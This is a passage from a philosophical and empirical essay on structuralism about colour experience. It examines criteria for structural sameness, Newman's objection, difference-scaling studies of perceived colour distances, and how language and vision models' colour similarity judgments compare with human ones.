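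Requiring exact distances to match can also fail to give each quality its own place. If the hue ring is a perfect circle with evenly spaced hues, every rotation preserves every distance, so red and green have the same relations to the rest of the ring. Squeezing the ring into an ellipse leaves four automorphisms under exact isometry but infinitely many under linear equivalence, because a linear map can turn the ellipse back into a circle, rotate it and squeeze it again. An irregular ring may have no automorphisms except the identity.

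So the stricter criteria can give colours their own places only if colour space is irregular enough, which is a question for experiment. There is some evidence that the space is irregular enough. Kob notes that yellows can be lighter than blues, which helps to distort the colour solid, and Lee, in *Objective Phenomenology*, describes human colour experience as a bounded, asymmetrical three-dimensional space. If colours fill that space, their ranking by similarity fixes the distances up to scale, so rank order also captures the asymmetry. Linear equivalence captures whatever irregularity no stretch can remove.

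Lee imagines aliens with a kind of experience whose structure is an unbounded, symmetrical, seven-dimensional space. By the automorphism condition, structuralism could be true of human colours but false of these alien experiences, which is an odd result for a general theory of experience. A metaphysical structuralist would have to argue that such experiences are impossible or that further relations break their symmetry.

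### Newman's objection

Unique places within a structure are of little use if almost anything has that structure. The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. He argued that if we know only that the world has a certain structure under some relation, we know only how many things there are, because any collection with the right number of members has that structure under some relation.

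Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, applies the objection to experience. The theorem behind it has a short proof. Suppose we pair 100 colours with 100 smells, one to one in any way, and define the "distance" between two smells as the distance between their partner colours. The smells then have exactly the same structure as the colours. This definition is legitimate because, mathematically, a relation is only a set of pairs or longer lists.

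Newman's objection relies on the freedom to choose relations that copy a structure exactly, so a stricter criterion of sameness does not answer it. The criteria restrict only how relations may be transformed. Someone who ruled out invented relations could still choose a criterion that is too easy to meet, as Kornblith and colleagues' theorem shows for linear maps when there are few stimuli.

With human subjects, a researcher can specify the relation in words, for example how similar two colours look. Kleiner argues that this does not work for systems that share no language with us or use words differently. A theory meant to cover them has to describe the structure abstractly, and then the objection applies in full. Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory (IIT), which calculates a mathematical structure from a system's causal organisation and identifies it with the system's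 experience. The calculation does not translate this structure into felt qualities.

Most replies, like Chalmers's demand for natural relations, limit which relations count. Kleiner points out that Lyre's appeal to space and time concerns what a subject can know about the world, not what a theorist may claim about experience. Kob counts only felt similarity among qualities and distances among patterns of neural activity. This rules out the invented distance between smells, because it does not match how similar the smells feel. But Kob admits that there are many ways to measure distance between neural patterns and that choosing one is hard. A researcher who tries enough measures may find a match by chance.

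Philosophers of representation face a similar problem and often add a condition about use. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that structural correspondences are too common to make anything a representation by themselves. A system must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. In rats, for example, certain brain cells are active when the animal is at particular locations, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. Invented relations would fail this test because the system does not use them. But Williams is writing about what internal states represent, so a structuralist who borrowed the condition would need a reason to think that use affects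 what an experience is like.

Kleiner's own repair requires each relation to have a counterpart in experience. The counterpart can't be just any experienced relation, because that could have nothing to do with the mathematical one. Requiring both relations to hold among the same number of qualities would help only a little, since very different relations can hold between two qualities. Kleiner therefore adds the test that he and Ludwig proposed, which in effect compares the structure's automorphisms with the changes that leave the experienced relation intact. The invented distance between smells fails this test unless people experience something that changes when, and only when, that distance does.

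This repair works least well where structuralism has a chance of being true, because a structuralist needs the identity to be the only automorphism. Kleiner acknowledges that automorphisms generally characterise a structure but stop doing so once only the identity is left, since adding more relations cannot reduce the number. When D is at (4, 5), for instance, the distances and their ranking have the same single automorphism, and so does almost any other ranking of the six pairs, so automorphisms cannot show which of these structures belongs to experience. Kleiner and Ludwig's argument that two incompatible structures can never share an aspect of experience has the same gap. It needs an automorphism of one structure that is not an automorphism of the other, and there is none if both have only the identity.

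### When no two people match

A criterion strict enough to give every colour its own place may leave no two people with the same colours. This objection comes from a dispute about meaning. Paul Churchland held that the meaning of a pattern of neural activity depends on its position in the space of possible patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that people with different spaces would then share no meanings, although people plainly do. Kob considers the same objection to structuralism about experience.

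Suppose Ann's and Bob's spaces of 100 colours differ only in the position of one green. Of the 4,950 distances, the 4,851 that do not involve that green are the same. The structures still differ under exact isometry and sameness up to scale. They also differ under linear equivalence, because the other 99 colours determine the linear map, and that map does not take Ann's green to Bob's. They are the same under rank-order equivalence only if the shift reverses no comparison between distances, which is unlikely when so many distances are close together. Under any criterion by which the structures differ, holism implies that Ann and Bob do not even see the same red. The structures are certain to be the same only under topological equivalence, which gives no colour a place of its own.

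One of Kob's replies is that experience doesn't have to be shared in the way that meaning does. Ann and Bob need a common meaning for "red" to talk to each other, but everyday colour words are so coarse that large differences in experience might go unnoticed. Researchers also want to find individual differences, so a method that reveals them is working as it should. This is a good answer to an objection modelled on Fodor and Lepore's, though it means accepting the conclusion that people's colour experiences differ. A metaphysical structuralist who relies on it will have a strict criterion of sameness that two people's experiences probably never meet.

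Kob also replies that researchers need only the methodological version of structuralism. Under that version, one displaced green no longer threatens to change what red is like. Researchers must still decide which of Bob's experiences corresponds to Ann's red when their spaces do not match perfectly. For this, Kob appeals to degrees of fit, which measures such as RSA provide. In some experiments, people's neural spaces share many structural properties but differ in detail, probably because of individual experience and genes.

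### Why a tolerance does not restore sameness

If the criterion ignores small differences, matching in structure cannot be the same relation as having experiences with the same character, because sameness of character is transitive and approximate sameness is not. Suppose the distance between red and orange is 3.0 for Ann, 3.2 for Bob and 3.4 for Carol, all other distances are the same for all three, and differences of up to 0.25 do not count. Ann then matches Bob and Bob matches Carol, but Ann and Carol differ by 0.4 and do not match. If matching meant sameness of character, Ann's red would have the same character as Bob's, and Bob's the same as Carol's, but Ann's would differ from Carol's, which is impossible.

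One could restore transitivity by counting two people as the same whenever a chain of matches links them. But then, if there are people at each of the 35 steps of 0.2 from a distance of 3 to a distance of 10, those at the two ends count as having the same experiences. One could also sort distances into fixed bands, such as 3.00 to 3.25 and 3.25 to 3.50. This is transitive, but it treats 3.01 and 3.24 as the same and 3.24 and 3.26 as different, and nothing in experience seems to mark the boundary.

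Tolerance also undermines the unique places that the strict criteria provide. Suppose D moves only from (3, 4) to (3.01, 4.02). All six distances are now different, so the identity is the only automorphism under every criterion except topological equivalence. But each of the rectangle's four original automorphisms changes no distance by more than about 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.25, all four are acceptable again, and A can change places with D. The tolerance that allows Ann and Bob to share a red may therefore make it unclear which of Bob's colours that red is. A structuralist needs the irregularities in colour space to be larger than the differences between people that the tolerance is meant to ignore.

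A more promising option is to claim only that different people's reds resemble each other, not that they are the same, since resemblance need not be transitive. Ann's red can closely resemble Bob's, and Bob's can closely resemble Carol's, even if Ann's and Carol's are less alike. This preserves the ordinary belief that people with normal vision see much the same colours. But it requires a measure of how alike two reds are, and a score for the fit between two whole colour spaces does not provide one. If all the misfit is among the greens, a holist has to say how much it affects the reds. Kob concedes that matching individual states may fail when the structures do not fully correspond.

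### Character that no criterion captures

Some philosophers conclude from these difficulties that experiences do have intrinsic qualities, as the traditional view holds. William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup, whom Kleiner cites, take Newman's problem as evidence for this view, since intrinsic qualities would give the relations something to hold between.

Lee argues that we can learn something about what an experience is like from structural facts, but never everything. If we knew that an alien species had a family of experiences with exactly the structure of human colour experience, we would know how many ways those experiences can vary and how their similarities are arranged. We would not know their qualities, which might be nothing like colours. Lee also thinks it plausible that qualities often explain structure. On that view, red resembles orange because of what red and orange are like,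 not the other way round.

The alien case gives a reason to doubt Kleiner's condition as a definition of structuralism. He says that if experiences have intrinsic properties, the structure has automorphisms other than the identity. But if human colour space is asymmetrical, so is the aliens' space, and every quality in each has a unique place. If Lee is right, qualities in corresponding places could still differ. A unique place within one subject's structure is therefore necessary for the metaphysical claim but not sufficient, because that claim also requires the same place to have the same character in every subject. A metaphysical structuralist will answer that the aliens' experiences are colour experiences, since they stand in all the same relations. Choosing among the five criteria cannot settle this disagreement, because the two structures match under all of them.

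Hendren and colleagues, who defend IIT, offer a different account of intrinsic character. They agree that a match in relations between experiences is necessary but not sufficient for two experiences to be the same. They think these relations leave out further structure inside each quality. They conjecture that redness, though it seems simple, has internal parts that introspection cannot separate, and that this structure explains why red is closer to orange than to blue. They present this as an answer to Newman, because the relations between qualities would then depend on what each quality is in itself. Kleiner, by contrast, treats Newman's problem as a threat to IIT. They disagree over whether the theory has connected its mathematics to experience.

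The proposal is hard to assess for colour, because Hendren and colleagues describe the internal structure of a colour as a placeholder that no one has yet worked out. If redness is a structure, the proposal would also need its own criterion for whether the internal structures of Ann's red and Bob's are the same, or similar enough, for the two reds to be alike. Hendren and colleagues say that the current version of IIT does not automatically supply a principled way to measure the similarity of two such structures, and they suggest adapting the existing method for aligning people's colour spaces without labels. That method compares the sizes of dissimilarities, so adopting it would mean treating amounts of difference, and not only their order, as part of what makes two reds alike.

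## What human similarity judgments can establish

A structuralist can count amounts of difference as part of experience only if there is some way to find out what they are. People's reports about colours contain no distances, so researchers use a model to derive them. These distances bear on phenomenal character only to the extent that they reflect how the colours look, and they may instead reflect how people arrive at their answers or what the model adds.

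Brainard (2022), in *Proximity matters*, explains that people can match any light with a mixture of three primary lights, and that the mixture matching two lights shone together is the sum of the mixtures matching each one alone. The amounts of the primaries serve as coordinates, and choosing different primaries changes the coordinates by an invertible linear map. Matching therefore determines a colour space only up to linear equivalence. *Categorical colour geometry* points out that in such a space one can compare the sizes of two differences only if they are parallel. The linear structure belongs to the lights, so these results do not support linear equivalence as the criterion for experiences. Adding one light to another is a physical operation, and matching does not show that any operation on experiences corresponds to it.

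### A hue circle from ranks

In *The Analysis of Proximities*, Shepard (1962) described a computer program for non-metric scaling, which reconstructs the distances between points from similarity data. The method assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, by some unknown rule that is the same for every pair.

The program arranges the points in a space and ranks the distances between them. Suppose people find A and B the most alike and A and C the least alike, but the current distances are 2 for AB, 5 for BC and 3 for AC. BC and AC are in the wrong order, so the program moves B and C closer together and A and C farther apart. It makes these adjustments for all pairs at once and repeats them until the order fits as well as possible, using as few dimensions as it can. Because only the order counts, squaring every similarity rating would not change the quality of the fit. Later programs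 measure the remaining misfit with a number called stress, which is zero for a perfect fit. Voteview's *The Color Circle* reproduces a textbook example with a stress of only 0.0316.

Shepard tried the program on the psychologist Gösta Ekman's 1954 data, in which 31 people rated the similarity of 14 spectral hues on a five-point scale. Ekman had explained the ratings with five factors, but Shepard's program needed only two dimensions. It placed the hues around a circle in order of wavelength, with a gap where the purples would be. The circular shape comes from the order of the ratings. People found violet more like deep red than like yellow, whereas on a straight line violet and deep red would be at opposite ends and so the least similar pair.

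The good fit in two dimensions is informative because 24 adjustable numbers reproduce the order of 91 similarities, one for each pair of the 14 hues. Placing the hues in a plane takes 28 coordinates, but four of these only fix the location, orientation and size of the whole figure. In 12 dimensions, any order of the similarities would fit.

It is less clear whose experience the ranking describes. A person who rates 91 pairs on a five-grade scale has to give many pairs the same grade. Even if they use the grades as evenly as possible, 783 of the 4,095 comparisons between pairs are ties. The full ranking appears only when the ratings of 31 people are averaged, and it might not match the ranking of any of them. The spacing of the hues also depends on the model, which fits the ratings to Euclidean distances in a plane. The ratings support a curved series of hues, with red and violet bending towards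 each other, much more strongly than they support any particular ratio between two distances.

### Choosing the larger difference

In difference scaling, which Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang introduced in its modern form in 2003, subjects compare differences directly. They see two pairs of stimuli, or three stimuli in a row, and choose the pair that differs more. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* traces the approach back to an experiment in which observers divided a range of greys into two intervals that looked equal.

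For greys ordered from dark to light, such choices yield an interval scale if they meet certain conditions:

- The choices are transitive, so the differences form a single ranking.
- Differences combine consistently. If *a* to *b* is at least as large as *a′* to *b′*, and *b* to *c* is at least as large as *b′* to *c′*, then *a* to *c* is at least as large as *a′* to *c′*.
- There are enough greys to mark off a copy of any smaller difference inside a larger one, and a finite number of equal steps covers any difference.

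One can then give each grey a number *ψ* so that people judge one difference larger than another exactly when the difference in *ψ* is larger. This fixes the proportions between differences. *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, which applies the method outside vision, notes that researchers can test the conditions for individual people and also measure differences too large for those people to miss.

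Real subjects are inconsistent, so Maloney and Yang added noise. For three stimuli in order, the subject is supposed to judge the upper difference larger when

[*ψ*₃ − *ψ*₂] − [*ψ*₂ − *ψ*₁] + *ε* > 0

where *ε* is random error with a normal distribution and the same spread for every comparison.

Even perfectly consistent choices do not show that experienced differences add up. Suppose the difference a person experiences between two greys is *f*(|*ψᵢ* − *ψⱼ*|), where *f* is any increasing function. Because *f* keeps the order, the person will make the same choices whatever *f* is. The scale is unique only because the theorist decided to use numbers whose differences add up. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, make the related point that an analysis that assumes additivity cannot test it. They therefore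 include *f* in the model and estimate its shape from how often people choose each answer.

### When the parts exceed the whole

If *f* flattens out, large differences look smaller than the small differences between them would suggest. The colour scientist Deane Judd proposed that colour vision works this way and called the effect diminishing returns. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) states it for two colours A and C and the colour B that people see as midway between them:

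Δ(*A*, *B*) + Δ(*B*, *C*) > Δ(*A*, *C*)

where Δ is the perceived difference. The proposal conflicts with a tradition going back to Helmholtz, which treats colour space as Riemannian. In a Riemannian space, the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, so the steps along that path always add up to the whole.

Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, tested the proposal with greys. People recruited online saw three greys in a row and chose which outer grey differed more from the middle one. In the 320 triads used, the outer greys were up to 30 units of lightness from the middle grey on the CIE L\*a\*b\* scale, and the two differences in a triad differed by 2.5, 5 or 10 units. Each person saw at most 70 triads, and each triad received 200 to 350 responses, which implies at least 900 participants. A model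 with a flattening *f* predicted held-out responses substantially better than one in which differences add. Bujack, Teti and colleagues concluded that colour space is not Riemannian.

Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*, repeated the experiment with 34 students in front of a calibrated screen. The proportions choosing each answer correlated at 0.93 with those from the online study. A model that used the standard lightness scale was 63.0% accurate. Fitting a new lightness scale raised accuracy to 65.1%, and adding *f* raised it to 66.4%. Only the gain from adding *f* tests diminishing returns, and it was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.061), though the fitted curve did flatten, as it had in the online study.

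The effect also appears outside the greys. Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, tested 755 people online with colours of equal lightness along two lines, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange. On both lines, accuracy fell as the differences grew, and *f* flattened. But the curve from the green–pink line predicted choices on the blue–orange line less well than the blue–orange line's own curve did. Bujack, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had told the laboratory in 2022 that ordinary geometry might be enough if a further function shortened the long distances. The 2025 results count against any single function of that kind. The shortest paths may still be the Riemannian ones, however. Teti (2022), in *Diminishing Returns in Color Perception*, found only weak evidence of a difference, and the effect was smaller than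 a bias in how people responded.

The method does not always find diminishing returns. When Teti and colleagues reanalysed judgments of how steeply a textured surface slants, the additive model predicted 93% of responses and the model with *f* only 64%. Since *f* can be a straight line, a gap this wide probably also reflects difficulty fitting the more flexible model.

### What falling accuracy shows

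The evidence from these experiments is that people choose less reliably when both differences are large. No one was asked to compare a whole difference with the sum of its parts. The table gives the chance of choosing the larger difference if *f*(*x*) = 60*x*/(60 + *x*) and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.

| Differences compared | After applying *f* | Chance of a correct choice | Noise that gives the same chance if differences add |
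|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 4.6 and 8.6 | 84% | 5.1 |
| 25 and 30 | 17.6 and 20.0 | 72% | 8.5 |

The last column describes a person who experiences the full differences but compares large ones less precisely, and who makes the same choices equally often. The same substitution works for every triad, since for any *f* one can choose the noise in each comparison to keep the probabilities the same. The data therefore support a flattening *f* only if the noise is constant, which the model assumes. If the noise grows with the size of the differences, the diminishing returns occur in judgment, and experienced differences may still add up.

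In both later studies, participants were told after each choice whether it was correct according to the experimenters' colour coordinates, and the 2025 study admitted only people who had scored well above chance in the 2022 study. Participants' answers may therefore also partly reflect what they had learned to count as a larger difference.

Brainard asks whether pooled answers could look non-Riemannian even if no individual's answers do, and says the answer is not obvious. An example shows that they can. Suppose half the participants experience each unit of lightness below the middle grey as 1.3 units and each unit above it as 1, while the other half do the reverse. For each participant, differences add up exactly. If the darker grey is 5 units from the middle and the lighter one 10, the differences are 6.5 and 10 for one group, and 5 and 13 for the other. Both groups tend to choose the lighter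 grey as more different from the middle, which is correct. If the greys are 25 and 30 units away, the differences are 32.5 and 30 for the first group, and 25 and 39 for the second. The first group now tends to choose the darker grey. With noise of standard deviation 5, the pooled accuracy falls from 85% to 65%.

Uncalibrated screens could create such groups online, because they may display the same series of greys with different spacing. The calibrated replication removes that cause, but people may also differ in how they see lightness. Like the online study, the replication fitted one model to everybody. Fitting a separate model to each person would be a better test.

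Brainard also notes that the 2022 study assumed, without testing, that the greys form a shortest path. If they did not, the distances between neighbouring greys would add up to more than the direct distance between the end points simply because the greys were a detour. The assumption is plausible, since it would be surprising if the shortest route between two greys passed through a tinted colour. But even if it holds, the direct distances could be the lengths of straight lines through a larger space, parts of which correspond to no colour. The greys might lie along a half circle, for example, with the straight lines cutting across it. Diminishing returns would then be compatible with Euclidean distances, and would rule out only the view that the distance between two colours is the length of a path through other colours.

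### Two sets of distances for the same colours

The same colours can have one structure when distances are measured by adding up small steps and another when people judge large differences directly. In an invented example, A, B, C and D lie in that order on a line from green to pink, and P, Q and R on a line from blue to orange. If two colours are *x* apart in summed small steps, their directly judged difference is 60*x*/(60 + *x*) on the first line and 30*x*/(30 + *x*) on the second. Both formulas leave very small distances almost unchanged and shrink large ones, and the second shrinks them more.

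| Pair | Sum of small steps | Judged directly |
|---|---|---|
| PQ | 15 | 10.0 |
| AB | 20 | 15.0 |
| CD | 30 | 20.0 |
| QR | 35 | 16.2 |
| BC | 40 | 24.0 |
| PR | 50 | 18.8 |
| AC | 60 | 30.0 |
| BD | 70 | 32.3 |
| AD | 90 | 36.0 |

AD is 4.5 times as large as AB in summed steps but only 2.4 times as large when judged directly, so the two structures are not the same even up to scale. They still give the same order for 33 of the 36 comparisons between pairs, and the Spearman correlation is 0.92. The other three comparisons are all between a pair on one line and a pair on the other. For instance, PR is larger than BC in summed steps but smaller when judged directly.

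If both lines had the same formula, the two structures would have the same rank order, so a ranking could never reveal diminishing returns. Non-metric scaling of the green–pink colours alone would place them on a straight line, where distances add, whichever set of distances produced the ranking. Le Gouic's uniqueness theorem does not remove this ambiguity, because it requires midpoints and the directly judged distances have none.

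The 2025 study suggests that the formula differs between lines, so even the ranking may depend on which set of distances one uses. But no triad in that study mixed the two lines. The comparison between the curves uses the noise as a common unit, so it assumes the noise is the same on both lines.

Summing the steps gives distances that do not fit a Euclidean plane, so they do not supply the coordinates that linear equivalence requires. According to *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization*, the distance around a ring of hues is about 4π times the ring's distance from grey, twice what it would be in a plane. If Ann's ring has 20 steps, opposite hues are then only about 3.2 steps apart through grey.

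### Which differences are phenomenal

Structuralists hold that similarity fixes the character of an experience, so they should prefer the directly judged differences to the summed steps. Someone who looks at red and green sees how different they look without passing through the colours in between or adding up steps. The sum depends on which route between the colours the theorist chooses, and it measures how finely a person can discriminate along that route.

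This preference counts against Rosenthal's construction, in which every just noticeable difference (JND) counts equally. If large differences shrink more on one line than on another, one pair of colours can look more different than another pair separated by the same number of steps, and Rosenthal could not dismiss that variation as merely physical. The evidence is indirect, because Stark, Turton and Bujack measured the steps with an industrial colour-difference formula rather than by counting JNDs. Colour categories may have a similar effect. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that the influence of categories grows with the size of the difference. Categories are part of the structure of experience if a difference between a blue and a green looks larger because it crosses a boundary, but not if people merely call it larger because the colours have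 different names.

Direct judgments also may not yield a single structure. In *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, Ennis and Zaidi (2019) asked people to set the midpoints between pairs of colours. They tested whether the settings fit a consistent geometry by using Varignon's theorem, that the midpoints of the sides of any four-sided figure form a parallelogram. They found that the geometry depended on the mental representation people used when judging similarity. That could mean that attending to colours differently changes how they look, or that people apply different standards to the same experiences. Some similarity judgments also violate the axioms of distance, as when people find one thing more like a second than the second is like the first. *The origin of color categories* suggests that a colour space with equal spacing for both small and large differences "may simply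 be unachievable", because the idea does not fit how the brain uses colour.

Metaphysical structuralists could use direct distances, if researchers can establish them. Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, define hue, saturation and lightness entirely from a metric of perceived similarity. At each level of lightness, for example, the neutral grey is the colour closest to black, a definition they say works only in a non-Riemannian space. Such definitions could replace the axis labels that Chalmers considers non-structural, provided that relations alone also pick out black. The metric itself has to come from what people see, so Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Research formalizes definitions essential to understanding color perception* (2026) goes too far in claiming that colour attributes are "not just in the eye of the beholder".

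*An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* observes that colour science still has no generally accepted perceptual metric. For now, human data are better evidence for the order of clearly unequal similarities than for the proportions between large differences. A stronger test would measure small steps and large differences in the same people, without telling them which answers are correct. Measuring the small steps is already feasible, since *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* maps them for eight individuals across a whole plane of equally bright colours. Measuring the large differences needs a method that does not assume constant noise.

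## Verdicts on machines that change with the criterion

Suppose a person's hues lie evenly around a circle, and the distance between two hues is the length of the straight line joining them. Five machines respond to the same stimuli, each with its own arrangement of internal states. The table shows whether each machine has the person's structure when each hue is compared with the machine's state for the same stimulus.

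| Machine | Exact isometry | Up to scale | Linear | Rank order | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: every distance is twice as large | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stretched: the circle is five times as long in one direction | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compressed: every distance becomes its square root | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uneven: the quarter from red to yellow fills half the circle | No | No | No | No | Yes |
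| Open: the hues lie on a straight line from red to purple | No | No | No | No | No |

These verdicts bear on experience only if the machine has hue experiences and the structure of those experiences follows the machine's internal distances. If both conditions hold, a structuralist who adopts the criterion must take "yes" to mean that red looks the same to the machine as it does to the person.

The stretched machine has the same structure as the person under the linear criterion but not under the rank-order criterion, and the compressed machine has the opposite verdicts. If red and green lie at the ends of the stretched machine's long axis, and yellow and blue at the ends of its short one, yellow is 2 from blue and 5.1 from red, while for the person it is 2 from blue and 1.4 from red. The compressed machine preserves the order of the distances but shrinks the ratios between them. Opposite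 hues are 1.41 times as far apart as hues a quarter-turn apart for the person, but only 1.19 times as far apart for the machine.

The verdicts on the uneven machine depend on labelling each state with the stimulus that produced it. Without these labels, and if the ring is continuous, the machine matches the person by all five criteria, because its states fill the same circle as the person's hues. The topological verdict on the open machine also depends on the ring being continuous, since any two samples of 20 hues are topologically equivalent.

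Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two real systems. Researchers have observed some reversals by applying two measures to the same data. Others are possible only in principle, because someone could construct systems that the measures would rank differently.

### Language models that rate colours

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 to 1. The prompt gave each colour as a hex code, which specifies amounts of red, green and blue, and included three human ratings as examples. The human data covered 14 spectral colours. Averaged over ten ratings per pair, GPT-4's answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with people's, and every model's correlation was above 0.6.

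Pearson correlation matches none of the five criteria. It reaches 1 when one set of dissimilarities equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a second constant. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with distances of 11, 12 and 13, although three colours separated by the first set of distances lie on a straight line and three separated by the second form a nearly equilateral triangle. A correlation of 1 guarantees the same rank order but not the same proportions. GPT-4's correlation is 0.89, which does not guarantee even the same rank order.

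The study cannot establish the topological verdict either. Marjieh and colleagues recovered a colour wheel from GPT-4's ratings of 23 colours, a set they made by extending the original 14 through interpolation. Only GPT-4 rated the larger set. The original 14 contain no purples, and without purples the human hues do not form a closed ring.

The same model can also group colours differently depending on the language of the prompt. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name 330 colour chips, again from hex codes. When prompted in Russian, it separated light blue (*golubój*) from darker blue (*sínij*), as Russian speakers do, but drew the boundary in a different place. Its most frequent name was *golubój* for 33 chips and *sínij* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. If these categories are part of the structure of experience, the model's structure depends partly on the prompt.

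In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used 93 colours and added controls. They had similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours from hex codes on the same 0–7 scale, and the researchers averaged five runs. They also calculated distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and CIE L\*a\*b\*, to check whether the models' answers merely reflected one of them.

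The table compares each system with people who have typical colour vision. The second measure is the search for the best pairing without labels.

| System | Spearman correlation | Colours paired correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 (91.4%) |
| CIE L\*a\*b\* | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7 (7.5%) |

CIE L\*a\*b\* comes second on the first measure and last on the second, so its observed order relative to GPT-3.5 reverses. The reversal depends on only 11 correct pairings against 4, where chance gives 1. The errors make it more convincing, because GPT-3.5's wrong pairings mostly joined similar colours, while those of CIE L\*a\*b\* did not. But the search for a pairing can stop short of the best solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times to reduce that risk.

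Either dropping the labels or using the sizes of the dissimilarities could have caused the reversal. A researcher could test which one did by converting all the dissimilarities to ranks before the search. If CIE L\*a\*b\* still failed, the sizes would not explain the failure.

The number of correct pairings is also an imperfect test of sameness up to scale, the criterion closest to it. Kawakita and colleagues rescaled each set of dissimilarities to run from 0 to 1, which removes the unit. Suppose a machine exactly copied the distances among 20 hues spaced evenly around a ring. Because the ring can be rotated or reflected without changing any distance, 40 ways of pairing all the hues would fit perfectly. An algorithm that chose among them at random would pair an average of one hue correctly, no better than chance. But a machine with compressed distances might have every colour paired correctly,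 provided its colours were arranged irregularly enough. GPT-4's 85 correct pairings show that the resemblance is close and that the 93 colours are arranged irregularly enough for most of them to have a recognisable place.

Other criteria would give different verdicts on the same data. A strict rank-order criterion implies that GPT-4 does not have the human structure, since its correlation is below 1. Strict topological equivalence holds between any two sets of 93 separate colours, so by that criterion GPT-4, RGB and colour-blind people all have the structure of typical colour vision. Kawakita and colleagues did not test for linear equivalence, though they reconstructed a three-dimensional space from each set of ratings for display.

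On both measures, GPT-4 is closer to people with typical colour vision than colour-blind people are. If GPT-4 had colour experiences, and if its ratings reported how colours looked to it, a structuralist who used either measure would have to say that its colour experiences were more like a typical person's than a colour-blind person's are. But it is doubtful that the ratings reported how colours looked to GPT-4. It was given hex codes and had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so its ratings may describe how colours look to people. The version of GPT-4 that takes images gave similar results from colour patches, with slightly fewer correct pairings, but it too could have learned what people say about colours.

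Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's internal states may not share the structure of its ratings. They could not check because they had no access to those states. They therefore did not make the comparison that matters most to a structuralist who locates the structure of experience in internal states.

### Newer models and internal states

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and later studies have changed the question instead of repeating the experiment. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) compared models that process images and text with a human space of eight psychological dimensions, including hue from red to green. The researchers rotated each model's eight-dimensional arrangement to fit the human one, then calculated a correlation for each dimension.

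Hue was the hardest dimension. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.75 on it, Gemma 3 scored 0.52, Llama 4 Scout 0.41 and GPT-4o 0.32. Two image models, CLIP and a ResNet-50 classifier, scored below 0.1. When the researchers gave GPT-4o ten dimensions and rotated them onto the eight human dimensions, its score rose to 0.80, higher than any of the eight-dimensional scores. But only GPT-4o had the extra dimensions, so this doesn't fairly reverse the ranking.

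It does show the effect of a looser criterion. The eight-dimensional comparison already permits some stretching, because a correlation ignores how far the states spread along a dimension. The stretched machine in the first table would score 1 on both dimensions if those dimensions lay along its long and short axes. The ten-dimensional comparison also ignores any structure the model has beyond the human dimensions. It therefore tests whether the model contains the human structure, not whether the two structures are the same, and a holist cannot treat the extra dimensions as harmless.

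*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the similarity between language models' colour representations and CIE L\*a\*b\*, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), peaks in the middle layers and collapses in later ones. It proposes that later layers serve to predict words, a task for which the perceptual arrangement of colours is not central. Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "red", scored higher than indirect ones. In control tests, the CIE L\*a\*b\* coordinates themselves scored high and shuffled coordinates scored near zero.

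CKA ignores uniform scale but is sensitive to stretching, so the collapse could have two causes. The later layers may have lost the arrangement, or they may keep it in a stretched form that a linear readout could still recover. In the second case, a middle and a late layer could have the same colour structure if the criterion is linear equivalence, but different structures if it is sameness up to scale. The reported scores cannot be used to tell which cause is right, so this reversal is only possible in principle. The scores also measure similarity to a colour space rather than to human judgments. Based on Kawakita and colleagues' data, a model that copied the distances of CIE L\*a\*b\* perfectly would match only 4 of 93 colours with people's in an unlabelled comparison.

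*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared 11 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, with human colour naming on 330 colour chips. A model fitted to a survey of 2,496 people gives each chip a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories, so a chip may belong partly to red and partly to dark red. Igali and Shamoi calculated how much each pair of chips differed in these memberships and in each encoder's states, then compared the two sets of differences with a Spearman correlation.

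Two masked autoencoders (MAEs), which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, scored highest, at 0.67 each. No other encoder scored above 0.58. When Igali and Shamoi removed the part of the agreement that an ordinary colour-difference formula could explain, the lead grew, with the better MAE scoring 0.47 and the best of the other encoders 0.28.

This reference contains only part of a human ranking, because two chips with no category in common get the maximum difference whether they are red and orange or red and green. The Spearman correlation therefore depends on how an encoder arranges colours that are close enough to share a category, and on whether it keeps the rest apart, which makes it closer to a test of neighbourhoods than of the whole ranking.

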